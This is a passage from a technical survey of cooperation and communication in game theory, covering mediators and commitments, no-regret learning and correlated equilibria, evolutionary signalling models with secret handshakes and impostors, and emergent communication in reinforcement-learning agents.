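| Player's choice | Other signs up | Other cooperates without signing | Other defects without signing |
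|---|---|---|---|
| Sign up | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate without signing | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect without signing | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If the other player signs up, signing up is the best response, so both signing up is an equilibrium in which each gets 3. Signing up is at least as good as defecting whatever the other player does. The players also cannot both gain by deviating together, because no outcome of the game gives both more than 3.

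The proof at the start of the section doesn't apply here, because the mediator adds an action that no other action dominates. A player who is only advised to cooperate can still defect against a partner who follows the advice, but a player who has signed up with the mediator no longer has that option.

The mediator works because its commitment is both binding and conditional. Signers cannot exploit each other, and a signer whose partner refuses is no worse off than a player who defects. If the mediator cooperated for every signer, whatever the other player did, signing would be the same as cooperating, and defecting would always give a higher payoff. Without binding power, "I will cooperate if you do" would be just another promise that either player could break.

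Tennenholtz's protocol is therefore a conditional commitment. A player can sometimes make one without a mediator. If player 1 can bind itself to cooperate when player 2 does and defect otherwise, player 2 gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. An ordinary contract also works if it takes effect only when both players have signed it and fines defectors more than 2 points. Each signer then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. To enforce the fine, a court must be able to find out who defected, which the inspectors in the earlier example could not do.

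Signing up changes what the signer can do, so none of this is cheap talk, and the revelation principle's limit on non-binding communication does not apply.

A mediator who cannot act for the players can still influence them by promising payments. In Chicken, the mediator could promise driver 1 four points if they crash and driver 2 three points if both swerve. Driver 1 then does better by being aggressive, whatever driver 2 does, and driver 2 does better by swerving, whatever driver 1 does. So driver 1 is aggressive, driver 2 swerves, and the mediator pays nothing. Tennenholtz reports that a mediator can obtain an outcome without paying exactly when that outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so the mediator would have to pay each player at least 2 points for cooperating. The minimum total, 4 points, equals what the two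 players together gain by cooperating.

Mediators who can act may also protect larger groups against pacts. Tennenholtz reports a result for games in which all n players have the same options and payoffs. If n is divisible by k! (1 × 2 × … × k), some mediator can achieve the largest possible total payoff in a way that no group of up to k players can profitably upset. His example is the Israeli parliament, where the theorem would cover pacts of up to five because it has 120 members, and 120 is 5!. The theorem doesn't cover pacts of two among the three players who divide 300 points by majority vote, because 3 is not divisible by 2. No mediator could help there, since any two players can refuse to sign up and outvote the third.

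A mediator who acts for the players needs their trust, just as one who only advises does. It must also know who has signed up before it acts. *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz) compares mediators with different amounts of information and shows that one natural class can achieve fair and efficient outcomes that withstand deviations by groups of players.

Even a perfectly reliable mediator does not guarantee cooperation. If neither player signs up and both defect, neither gains by signing up alone, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. But it is fragile, because a player who signs up alone still gets 1, whereas a player who hunts stag alone in the Stag Hunt ends up worse off.

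## What is proved about agents that learn

Even when an equilibrium exists, agents may not find it. The best-known theorems about learning show that agents with no prior knowledge of a game can reach correlated equilibrium, or coarse correlated equilibrium, by following simple rules. The agents play the same game many times, without a mediator or messages, and adjust their play based on earlier rounds.

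### Two kinds of regret

The theorems measure a learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by changing its past actions according to some rule. Write aᵢᵗ for player i's action in round t and a₋ᵢᵗ for everyone else's. After T rounds, external regret compares the player's average payoff with that of the best single action:

External regret = max over b of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ)].

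Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action:

Swap regret = max over φ of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(φ(aᵢᵗ), a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ)],

where φ is a rule such as "swerve whenever I was aggressive, and change nothing else". Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because φ can also replace every action with the same one.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, uses a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 to both players. Suppose the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. Each wins half the time and averages 0 per round. Always playing rock would also average 0, and always playing paper or scissors would do much worse because of the ties, so external regret is zero. But whenever a player plays paper, the opponent plays scissors and wins. Replacing paper with rock would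 turn each of those losses into a win, gaining 2 points in half the rounds, so swap regret is 1 per round.

In games with two actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, a learner that eliminates external regret also eliminates swap regret. In Chicken, for example, always swerving differs from what a driver did only in the rounds where the driver didn't swerve, so comparing the two is the same as swapping every aggressive move for a swerve.

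A no-regret learner's average regret falls to zero whatever the other agents do. Always playing the action with the best record so far does not achieve this. If there are two actions, an opponent who can predict the learner's choice can make that action earn 0 and the other earn 1 in every round. The learner then earns nothing, although playing one of the actions throughout would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds. The same method works against any predictable learner, so a no-regret learner has to randomise.

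A standard rule, exponential weights, gives each action a weight that grows with the total payoff it has earned or would have earned. The learner picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / T) after T rounds. In Chicken, this bound is about 0.17 points a round after 10,000 rounds, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took can estimate the other actions' payoffs by sometimes trying them, which raises the bound to about 0.31.

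In 2007 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build a learner with no swap regret out of learners with no external regret. It runs one copy of the simpler learner for each action. The copy for "aggressive", for example, learns what to play instead. In each round the learner sets its action probabilities so that picking a copy with those probabilities and playing that copy's choice leaves each action's probability unchanged. In the long run, no fixed replacement for an action does better than the choices of that action's copy, so no swap can improve on the learner's record.

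### From regret to equilibrium

A thought experiment links regret to equilibrium. After T rounds, a mediator picks one of the past rounds at random and privately recommends to each player the action they took in it. If everyone obeys, each player's expected payoff is their own past average. If the others obey, a player who always plays b instead would gain exactly their regret for not having always played b, and a player who replaces each recommended action according to φ would gain exactly their regret for that swap.

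The record of joint actions is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player has external regret, and a correlated equilibrium if no player has swap regret. If some regret remains, the record is an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than that amount by deviating. Hartline credits the result for correlated equilibrium to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1997) and to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2000). No comparable result holds for Nash equilibrium, because a group of learners is itself an algorithm and, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can quickly compute a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game.

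### Four rounds of Chicken

Hart and Mas-Colell's rule is called regret matching. After each round, a driver considers every round in which they took the same action as in the latest one. They add up how much more the other action would have earned in those rounds and divide by the total number of rounds played so far. The result is their regret. If it is positive, they switch actions with a probability proportional to it, and otherwise they repeat their action. Here the probability is the regret divided by 4, which is always below 1 because the regret cannot exceed 3.

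Suppose both drivers start out aggressive:

| Round | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Payoffs | Driver 1's regret and chance of switching | Driver 2's regret and chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aggressive | Aggressive | 0, 0 | 3, so 3/4 | 3, so 3/4 |
| 2 | Pacific | Pacific | 8, 8 | 1, so 1/4 | 1, so 1/4 |
| 3 | Aggressive | Pacific | 10, 3 | 1/3, so 1/12 | −1/3, so 0 |
| 4 | Aggressive | Pacific | 10, 3 | −1/4, so 0 | −1, so 0 |

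After the crash, each driver would have gained 3 by swerving, and in this run both switch. They cooperate in round 2, but each would have gained 2 by being aggressive. Driver 1 happens to switch in round 3 and driver 2 doesn't. From round 4 on, neither regrets anything, so driver 1 gets 10 and driver 2 gets 3 each round. If only driver 2 had switched in round 3, their payoffs would be reversed.

### Correlation without messages

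In each round, the learners randomise separately. Their actions become correlated over the whole record because both react to the same past.

In Hartline's rock–paper–scissors, players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator, just by watching each other's actions. Suppose they take turns switching to the best response to the other's last action, starting from rock against scissors. They cycle through the six combinations that are not ties, so they average 0. Over many rounds, each combination makes up a sixth of the record, which is a correlated equilibrium, and someone who saw only these totals might suspect a mediator. If each player instead chose independently at random with the same overall frequencies, they would tie a third of the time and average −2.

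The players in this example keep cycling, and only their average behaviour converges. The theorems guarantee nothing more in general, so we can't use them to predict what a group of learners will do in its ten-thousandth round.

### Why no-regret learners defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guarantee rules out lasting cooperation. In any round where a player cooperates, defecting would have earned 2 more points if the partner cooperated and 1 more if not. A player who cooperates in a fraction f of the rounds therefore has external regret of at least f per round, so f must fall to zero. With exponential weights, a player cooperates on average in at most about 8 per cent of the first 10,000 rounds and at most 0.8 per cent of the first million. Here actual play also settles on defection, because defection's lead over cooperation in total points grows by at least 1 every round.

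This result is consistent with patient players cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because regret holds the partner's past actions fixed and ignores how the partner would have reacted. A patient player whose partner threatens to defect forever after any defection can do no better than cooperate for 3 points a round. But the player still has an external regret of 2 a round, because defecting against the partner's recorded actions would have earned 5 each time. A learner that eliminates this regret ends the cooperation, so low regret is a poor goal for an agent whose partners respond to its actions.

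When the players can talk before each round, each learner chooses a plan consisting of a message to send and an action for every message it might hear. If its swap regret over these plans vanishes, it must still end up defecting, because otherwise it would have earned more by sending the same messages and always defecting.

External regret is a weaker test, and some cooperation can pass it. Suppose each player has three possible passwords, and a random schedule known to both sets the right one for each player in each round. Both players send their passwords, cooperate if they hear the right one and defect otherwise, so each gets 3. A player who always sent the same word and defected would send the right word only a third of the time and average (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 2.33. This scheme is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium of the game with messages, while the game without messages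 has none that includes cooperation. Ordinary learners would not keep the scheme up, however. With exponential weights, the plan of sending a given word and always defecting gains weight relative to every plan that sends the same word and sometimes cooperates.

### Which equilibrium learners reach

Where cooperation is possible, the theorems allow a wide range of outcomes. In the worst correlated equilibrium of Chicken, the drivers crash a quarter of the time and exactly one swerves the rest of the time, so each averages 4.875. In the best, each averages 7.14. No-regret learners could end up at either, at anything in between, or in the lopsided outcome of the four rounds above.

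In the Stag Hunt, players have no regret whether both hunt stag or both hunt hare, so where learners start can determine which outcome they reach. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) plots the paths of learners from four starting points in a version of the game. Three paths led to the worse equilibrium, and only the one that started close to the better equilibrium reached it.

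A player who knows how the others learn can also exploit them. In Chicken, a driver who is aggressive in every round teaches any no-regret learner to swerve. Some learners can be exploited further. Hartline describes a game in which a leader who commits to a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, can get no more than 0 against a partner who responds optimally. Against a learner that uses exponential weights, the leader can average about 1 point a round by playing one action for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half. The learner's best reply to the second action did badly in the first half, and those losses keep the learner from choosing it until the game is nearly over.

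A learner with no swap regret evaluates each action over the rounds in which it used that action, so it detects the change much sooner. In games without private information, a leader facing such a learner can do no better in the long run than it would with a fixed strategy. In Chicken, however, a fixed strategy already gives the leader 10.

### Learners with private information

When players have types, a learner needs a strategy for each type it might have. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) proves that if each type of each player has no external regret, play converges to a Bayesian version of coarse correlated equilibrium. *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) finds that play converges to communication equilibrium if players have no regret in a stronger sense that covers both lying and disobedience.

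Let πᵗ(θ) be the probabilities with which a player of type θ chooses each action in round t. Let uᵗ(θ, a) be the expected payoff of action a for that type, given the others' strategies. Fujii's untruthful swap regret, averaged over rounds, is

max over ψ and φ of (1/T) Σₜ E[uᵗ(θ, φ(θ, a′)) − uᵗ(θ, a)],

where a is drawn from πᵗ(θ) and a′ from πᵗ(ψ(θ)). The rule ψ replaces the player's true type with another, and φ then changes the resulting action. For example, a bidder who values an item highly might regret not having bid as they do when they value it less, plus one dollar.

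The proof again uses an imaginary mediator, who picks a past round at random. Each player reports a type, and the mediator recommends an action drawn from what that player would have done as that type in that round. Players report types only in the proof, not while learning. A player who lies gets an action meant for another type, so the gain from lying and disobeying together is exactly the untruthful swap regret. If every player's untruthful swap regret vanishes, the record of play converges to a communication equilibrium.

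Fujii's algorithm also runs many small learners. For each type, one learner learns which type to imitate. For each combination of true type, imitated type and suggested action, another learner learns which action to take instead. With 10 types and 5 actions, a player runs 510 learners. The player then combines their outputs into a rule for changing its strategy and computes a strategy that the rule leaves unchanged.

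Fujii (2025), in *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games*, proved that for a player with |Θ| types and |A| actions, total regret after a large number of rounds T grows at most in proportion to √(T · max(log |Θ|, |A| log |A|)). Average regret per round therefore goes to zero, and the bound grows slowly with the number of types because it depends only on their logarithm. Fujii also proved that every algorithm must, in the worst case, have regret of at least a constant times √(T log |Θ|). In the proof, coin flips decide which action is right for some of the types. No algorithm can predict the flips, but when there are many other types to imitate, one of them will have matched the flips unusually well by luck. The difficult step was to construct payoffs that force the algorithm to treat different types differently, since imitation otherwise gains nothing. Fujii therefore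 describes the upper bound as tight in the number of types.

The learners in Fujii's procedure need a lot of information. After choosing their randomised strategies in each round, they share them in full, including what they would have done as types they didn't have. They also need to know how likely the others' types are. The learners in the 2015 result by Hartline and colleagues need only feedback on their own payoffs.

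The communication equilibria that learners reach in Fujii's theorem also lack much of what makes a mediator useful, because players could reach them without telling each other anything they know. Each player's imagined recommendation depends only on the chosen round and that player's own report, a property Fujii calls strategy representability. In the earlier example with two projects, the learners therefore get at most 1/2 each on average, as they would if player 1 could not report which project is good.

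### How good the outcome must be

For some games, theorists can guarantee a share of the best possible total payoff without knowing which equilibrium the learners reach. Tim Roughgarden called a game (λ, μ)-smooth if each player has an alternative action such that, whatever everyone is currently doing, the payoffs from switching one at a time add up to at least

λ × (best possible total) − μ × (current total).

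A player without regret earns at least as much as it would have earned from the alternative. Summing over the players gives W ≥ λ · OPT − μW, where W is the average total and OPT is the best possible total. So W is at least λ/(1 + μ) times OPT.

Fujii extended this guarantee to the equilibria that the learners with private types reach, under a slightly weaker form of smoothness. The extended guarantee requires the players' types to be independent and each player's payoff not to depend on the other players' types. The example with two projects does not meet the second requirement, because player 2's payoff depends on what player 1 knows. So the guarantee does not cover games in which players most need to share information.

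Auctions often satisfy the conditions, though researchers usually count the seller's revenue as part of the total and use a slightly different formula. Hartline and colleagues list a guarantee of about 63 per cent of the best possible total for several first-price auctions held at once, if each extra item is worth less to a bidder who already has others. For all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, the guarantee is 50 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best guarantee this method can give is a third, which is what mutual defection yields (2 points out of a possible 6).

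### Steering learners with payments and advice

Someone outside the game can sometimes push learners towards a better equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues studied a mediator who watches the players and can pay them, and assumed only that the players are no-regret learners.

In the Stag Hunt, the mediator could promise a small bonus α to anyone who hunts stag, plus 7 more if their partner hunts hare. If the partner hunts stag, hunting stag then earns 9 + α and hunting hare earns 8. If the partner hunts hare, the payoffs are 7 + α and 7. Hunting stag is therefore better by at least α whatever the partner does, so the learners come to hunt stag just as they come to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Once both hunt stag, the mediator pays each of them only α.

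A smaller bonus costs less, but agents learn from it more slowly. If average regret shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds, the share of rounds spent hunting hare is at most about 1/(α√T), where α is the bonus. Setting α to about T^(−1/4) makes both this share and the average payment shrink at that rate. Zhang and colleagues proved that the total payment must still grow with the number of rounds, since any fixed budget is eventually too small. A no-regret learner's total regret can keep growing as long as its average falls, so the learner can eventually ignore any fixed sum and still count as no-regret.

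The payments can shrink only because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. To sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator would have to pay in full every round.

Zhang and colleagues show that payments alone cannot steer learners to every equilibrium. They give a game whose best Nash equilibrium requires randomising, and no payment scheme can lead learners there without advice. If the mediator also sends recommendations, it can steer learners to any correlated or communication equilibrium, because following the advice is then a strategy that small payments can reward. In Chicken, the mediator could teach the drivers to follow the three cards and earn an average of 7 each. Messages help learners here, but they come from a trusted mediator who also pays for obedience.

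Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves made, not the players' full strategies. The mediator must then be able to make larger single payments as the number of rounds T grows, and the guaranteed rate falls to T^(−1/8).

The mediator can also be a learner. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) set a mediator who proposes a plan against an opponent who searches for a profitable way to lie or disobey. With a suitable learning rule, the mediator's actual strategy converges to the best plan, not just the average of its strategies over time. This method computes a good plan before offering it to anyone, but it does not show that independent agents would find the plan themselves.

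### Larger games and faster learning

Swap regret becomes much harder to eliminate as the number of options grows, and games with many moves have exponentially many strategies. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) cites proofs that, without further structure, the number of rounds needed must grow either polynomially with the number of actions or exponentially as the permitted regret shrinks.

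*On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) gives bounds for two known methods of reducing average swap regret to ε when a player has N strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring smaller factors, Blum and Mansour's method takes roughly N/ε² rounds and a newer one takes about (log N)^(1/ε). A player with 100 yes-or-no decisions has about 10³⁰ strategies. For ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 10³² and 10¹⁸ rounds, so neither guarantee is of practical use.

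Private information alone is less of an obstacle. *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* gives learning rules that reach an approximate correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that does not depend on the number of types. The paper also proves that learners need far more rounds in games with many moves, even to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium.

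Researchers have therefore looked for weaker kinds of regret that are easier to eliminate. One is linear swap regret, which covers only replacements that a linear formula can describe. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) classifies Fujii's untruthful swap regret as a variant of it.

These limits matter for agents that talk, because conversation adds moves to a game. With ten possible messages and three rounds of talk, a player must plan for a thousand sequences of messages from one partner. Deep reinforcement learning can handle games of this size, but it lacks the guarantees described here.

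## Simulations of evolving populations

Evolutionary models use much simpler agents than the no-regret theorems. Each agent plays a fixed strategy against others. Learning happens at the level of the population, as strategies that earn more become more common, either because the agents using them leave more offspring or because others copy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* notes that this "evolution" need not be biological and can also mean changes in beliefs and norms over time.

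If agents can send signals before they play, a strategy specifies which signal to send and which action to take after each signal the agent might receive. The signals have no meaning at first. Two signals allow 8 strategies, and ten allow 10,240.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, any small group that tries something else earns less and dies out. These models are good for testing whether a convention can arise among agents that have none, and whether it can resist invaders. They are a poor guide to agents with a rich language or flexible learning, because the agents in these models choose from a fixed list of strategies and usually send a single symbol. They cannot explain a past defection or work out why a partner might lie.

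### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, showed that a costless signal can dislodge a bad convention. Suppose everyone in a population hunts hare, and there is a signal that nobody uses. A few mutants appear who use it as what Robson called a secret handshake, hunting stag with anyone else who sends it and hare with everyone else.

With these Stag Hunt payoffs, hare hunters get 7 whoever they meet. A mutant also gets 7 from a hare hunter, but 9 from another mutant. If mutants make up a fraction m of the population, they average 7 + 2m, which is more than 7 however few they are. They therefore spread until everyone sends the signal and hunts stag, at which point the signal no longer distinguishes anyone. Without the signal, stag hunters would spread only if they started as more than 7/8 of the population.

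The mutants are vulnerable to impostors, who send the signal and then hunt hare. When an impostor meets a mutant, the impostor gets 8, which is more than an ordinary hare hunter gets, and the mutant gets 0. On average, mutants do better than impostors only if they make up more than 7/8 of the agents who send the signal. This is the same threshold as before, applied only to the senders. The signal must therefore be unused or nearly unused when the mutants appear. If many hare hunters already send it, it doesn't help the mutants recognise a partner.

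A population may block the handshake by accident if its members together already send every available signal and hunt hare whatever signal they receive. This is a babbling equilibrium, and it may not last. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, Kim and Sobel (1995) studied populations in which any strategy that does at least as well as the current worst performer has some chance of entering. Hare hunters gain nothing by keeping every signal in use, so under such a rule a signal can fall out of use by chance and become available for the handshake.

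### One cycle in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The handshake also supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only temporarily. In a population of silent defectors, everyone gets 1. Mutants who send the signal and cooperate only with others who send it get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else, so they spread. Impostors who send the signal but defect then get 5 from each mutant. These impostors earn more than the mutants in every possible mixture, whereas in the Stag Hunt they fail once the mutants are common enough.

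The average payoffs over one cycle are:

| Stage | Population | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The handshake appears | 99% silent defectors, 1% handshakers | Defectors 1, handshakers 1.02 |
| It spreads | 50% silent defectors, 50% handshakers | Defectors 1, handshakers 2 |
| Impostors appear | 99% handshakers, 1% impostors | Handshakers 2.97, impostors 4.96 |
| Cooperation collapses | 25% handshakers, 75% impostors | Handshakers 0.75, impostors 2 |
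| A new handshake appears | 99% impostors, 1% users of a new signal | Impostors 1, new handshakers 1.02 |

By the last stage, nearly everyone sends the old signal and defects, so the signal is worthless. Cooperation can start again only with a signal that nobody is using. Robson therefore concluded that a population can reach the better outcome of the one-shot game temporarily but not permanently.

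He was more hopeful about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where his argument seemed to make cooperation "ultimately inevitable". When players are patient, that game has cooperative equilibria as well as mutual defection, so a handshake can move the population from defection to cooperation, as in the Stag Hunt.

*Coevolution of Cooperation, Preferences, and Cooperative Signals in Social Dilemmas* proves that when preferences evolve along with signals, a population can settle into a permanent cycle in which cooperation disappears and returns.

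### Staying ahead of the impostors

The proportion of time a population cooperates depends on how quickly impostors find the current signal and how quickly cooperators find a new one. In *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) varied the number of signals available to a finite population and calculated the proportion of time it spent in each state. Having more signals favoured cooperative strategies.

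Counting strategies suggests why cooperation is harder to break and easier to restart when there are more signals. Suppose there are k signals, and everyone sends the same one and cooperates only with those who send it. The probability that a random new strategy sends that signal and defects on hearing it is 1/(2k), which is 1/4 for two signals and 1/20 for ten. If everyone instead sends the same signal and defects, the probability that a random new strategy is a handshake using another signal is (k − 1)/(4k), which is 1/8 for two signals and 9/40 for ten.

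More signals still don't make cooperation stable. The first impostor immediately gets 5 from its partners instead of 3, whereas the first handshaker has no other handshakers to cooperate with and gets 1 like everyone else. Selection also doesn't stop cooperators from drifting into cooperating in response to a signal that nobody sends. If they do, an impostor can exploit them by sending that signal and defecting.

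*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulated 1,800 agents with 100 signals, using the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as here. Each signal reduced its sender's payoff by a fixed amount of up to half a point, so the signals were not quite cheap talk. Agents met in random pairs and responded only to their partner's signal. Cooperation survived, but defection was more common. In most pairs one agent cooperated and the other defected, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. Signals spread while partners cooperated with their senders and declined once many defectors used them, as in Robson's cycle. Very strong selection, which makes small differences in payoff matter more, led to more mutual defection.

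Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to reproduce these results with equations that track only how common each signal is and how often agents cooperate with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equations predicted that cooperation would fall towards zero. Cooperation survived when they added a bonus for rare signals, to represent the period before defectors catch up. They chose the size of the bonus themselves, and it was much larger for the Prisoner's Dilemma than for the other games. The equations therefore show that an advantage of this size would sustain some cooperation, but not that new signals get one that large.

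In the Stag Hunt, the simulated agents cooperated almost all the time. This is weaker evidence for signalling than it looks, because the payoffs made cooperation easy. Hunting stag was the better choice if the partner's probability of hunting stag was above 1/3. In the version used here, the threshold is 7/8. Agents choosing at random would hunt stag half the time, which is above the 1/3 threshold.

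### Conventions that replace a mediator

In Chicken, signals can indicate which driver should give way, as the mediator's cards do, as well as identify cooperators. Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, asked whether a population could come to use meaningless natural events for this purpose. The University of Pennsylvania's account, *How superstitions spread* (2019), gives the example of a cyclist who sees a black cat near a crossing and takes it to mean "stop", or to mean that the other cyclist will stop.

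A norm in this model specifies what people should do when they observe an event and what they should expect from others. People follow a norm only if doing so seems worthwhile given those expectations, and they imitate the beliefs of those who do well. Morsky and Akçay proved that an evolutionarily stable norm must be consistent, meaning that following it is a best response when others follow it too.

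*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) works out a simplified version for Chicken. Each driver sees a signal that suggests stopping or going. A norm combines one of four ways to respond to the two signals with one of four ways to expect the other driver to respond, for 16 norms in total. Always stopping is never the best plan with the example's payoffs and signals, which eliminates four norms. Under the other 12, drivers follow the signal, do the opposite, or always go. These three rules compete with a default in which drivers ignore the signal and randomise as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

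Drivers who follow the signal can earn up to about 1.8 times as much as those who randomise. That figure comes from the extreme case where the total payoff is the same whether both drivers stop or only one does, so a public coin would work just as well. With the Chicken payoffs used here, the best signal raises the average payoff from 6 to 7.14, about 1.2 times as much.

Evolution does not always select the better norm. Puelma Touzel found that when the signals often told both drivers to stop, populations from the great majority of starting points evolved to follow the signals. When both drivers were told to stop less often, more starting points led to the opposite norm, in which drivers go when told to stop.

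A population can evolve a correlated equilibrium that leaves it worse off than it would be without signals. With the payoffs used here, and signals that never show "go" to both drivers, the opposite norm (going on "stop" and stopping on "go") can sustain itself if both drivers see "stop" in less than a quarter of rounds. Drivers who follow this norm crash in those rounds. If that happens in a fifth of all rounds, each driver averages 5.2, less than the 6 they would get by randomising without signals.

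The population in this example also relies on correlation supplied by the modeller, who fixes the probabilities of the signals. The population only learns how to read them. Puelma Touzel suggests that drivers could instead use other pairs' behaviour in the previous round as their signal, which would remove the need for an outside source. Even then, a norm based on such signals could not sustain cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

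### Neighbours and random exploration

In a well-mixed population, any agent can meet any other. If agents interact with and copy only their neighbours, cooperators can form clusters and mostly meet each other. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) combined this effect with cheap talk by letting agents signal an intention to cooperate before playing a donation game, a form of Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can give up some payoff to increase the other's by more.

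In the well-mixed version, talk sustained cooperation only when payoffs had little influence on whom agents copied. When that influence was weakest, each of the four strategies made up about a quarter of the population, which is what chance alone would produce. When agents lived on a square grid with four neighbours each, cooperation survived under a much wider range of conditions.

This success depends partly on an assumed "reasoning cost", which reduces the payoffs of agents who respond to signals or who signal and then defect. Unconditional cooperators and silent defectors don't incur it, and signalling itself has no cost. Without the reasoning cost, cooperation on the grid survived only when the cost of helping was no more than about 2 per cent of the benefit it gave.

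In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) extended the model to all eight strategies possible when agents either signal or stay silent. They simulated 2,500 agents for 30,000 rounds. Agents usually copied a neighbour, strongly preferring those who earned more. With a small probability, they instead switched to a random strategy, which Song and colleagues call exploration.

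Cooperation was highest when agents explored in about one update in a thousand. This held on grids, random networks, and small-world networks, which have mostly local links and a few long-distance ones. With 2,500 agents, that rate means two or three random switches per round. At a rate of one in 100,000, there is only one switch every 40 rounds, and populations that began with every agent defecting stayed that way.

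With enough exploration, the population goes through a cycle:

1. Agents who signal, and who cooperate only with others who signal, invade the silent defectors. These are Robson's handshakers.
2. Unconditional cooperators replace them, because they cooperate just as well and save the reasoning cost.
3. Silent agents who defect against signallers and cooperate with other silent agents exploit the unconditional cooperators.
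4. Silent defectors exploit those agents in turn, and the cycle starts again.

The impostors who end cooperation in Robson's version play no part in this cycle. Song and colleagues suggest that a moderate reasoning cost limits such strategies, so the result depends heavily on that cost.

With one random switch in 10,000 updates, cooperation reached high peaks separated by long periods of defection. When switches happened once in 100 updates or more often, they broke up the clusters of cooperators before they could grow. The best rate lies between these two.

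In well-mixed populations, cooperation failed without exploration and rose only slightly with it. On scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration and fell steadily as exploration increased, probably because random switches disrupted the well-connected cooperators.

The peak also disappeared when the reasoning cost was high or the temptation to defect was strong, and Song and colleagues tested only mild temptations. In their games, the gain from defecting against a cooperator was at most 0.3 times each player's gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, both gains are 2 points.

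## Experiments with trained reinforcement-learning agents

Agents with neural networks can learn much more complicated behaviour than those in evolutionary models. A neural network turns inputs, such as images and messages, into choices, and training adjusts it so that well-rewarded choices become more likely. These agents start without a language, and the theorems about no-regret learners don't cover them, so researchers have had to test by experiment whether they learn to communicate.

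### Adding a message channel

To add a communication channel, a designer gives each agent's network an extra output for the message it sends and an extra input for the other agent's latest message. Foerster, Assael and colleagues did this with Q-learning in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A Q-learning agent estimates how much reward each choice will bring, usually takes the choice with the highest estimate, and updates that estimate when it sees the reward. The agents kept separate estimates for actions and messages.

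A message can benefit its sender only if the receiver acts on it. If the receiver misreads a useful message, the sender gets no reward and learns not to send it again. To discover a code by trial and error, the agents have to happen to try a message and the matching response at about the same time.

Foerster and colleagues give an example in which neither agent learns anything. Each agent sees its own random digit, 0 or 1. Agent 1 sends one of two symbols, and agent 2 then chooses between two actions. One action is right if the digits match and the other if they differ. Both agents get 1 point if agent 2 is right and −1 if not. As long as the symbols mean nothing, each action is right half the time, so every action and every symbol earns an average of zero points. If the agents' estimates are also zero, they are correct on average, so training has no average error to correct.

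In this example, a code could start by chance. If agent 1 happened to send one symbol slightly more often after seeing a 1, agent 2 would earn slightly more reward by responding to it. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in many tasks a code can't start this way. If one action is clearly best without communication, the receiver should ignore any message that is only slightly informative.

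Suppose the world is in state A 70 per cent of the time and in state B otherwise, and both agents get 1 if the receiver names the state correctly. Without messages, the receiver always names A. Now suppose the sender starts to favour one symbol in state B, sending it with probability 1/2 + e in state B and 1/2 − e in state A. When the receiver gets this symbol, naming B is better only if

0.3 × (1/2 + e) > 0.7 × (1/2 − e), which means e > 0.2.

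The sender would have to use the symbol more than 70 per cent of the time in state B, and less than 30 per cent of the time in state A, before the receiver had any reason to respond. Until then, the sender gets the same reward whatever it sends, so it has no incentive to move towards those frequencies. Many training methods also give agents a small bonus for varying their choices, to keep them exploring. Eccles and colleagues note that this bonus makes the problem worse, because it pushes messages back towards randomness.

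### When the agents share a reward

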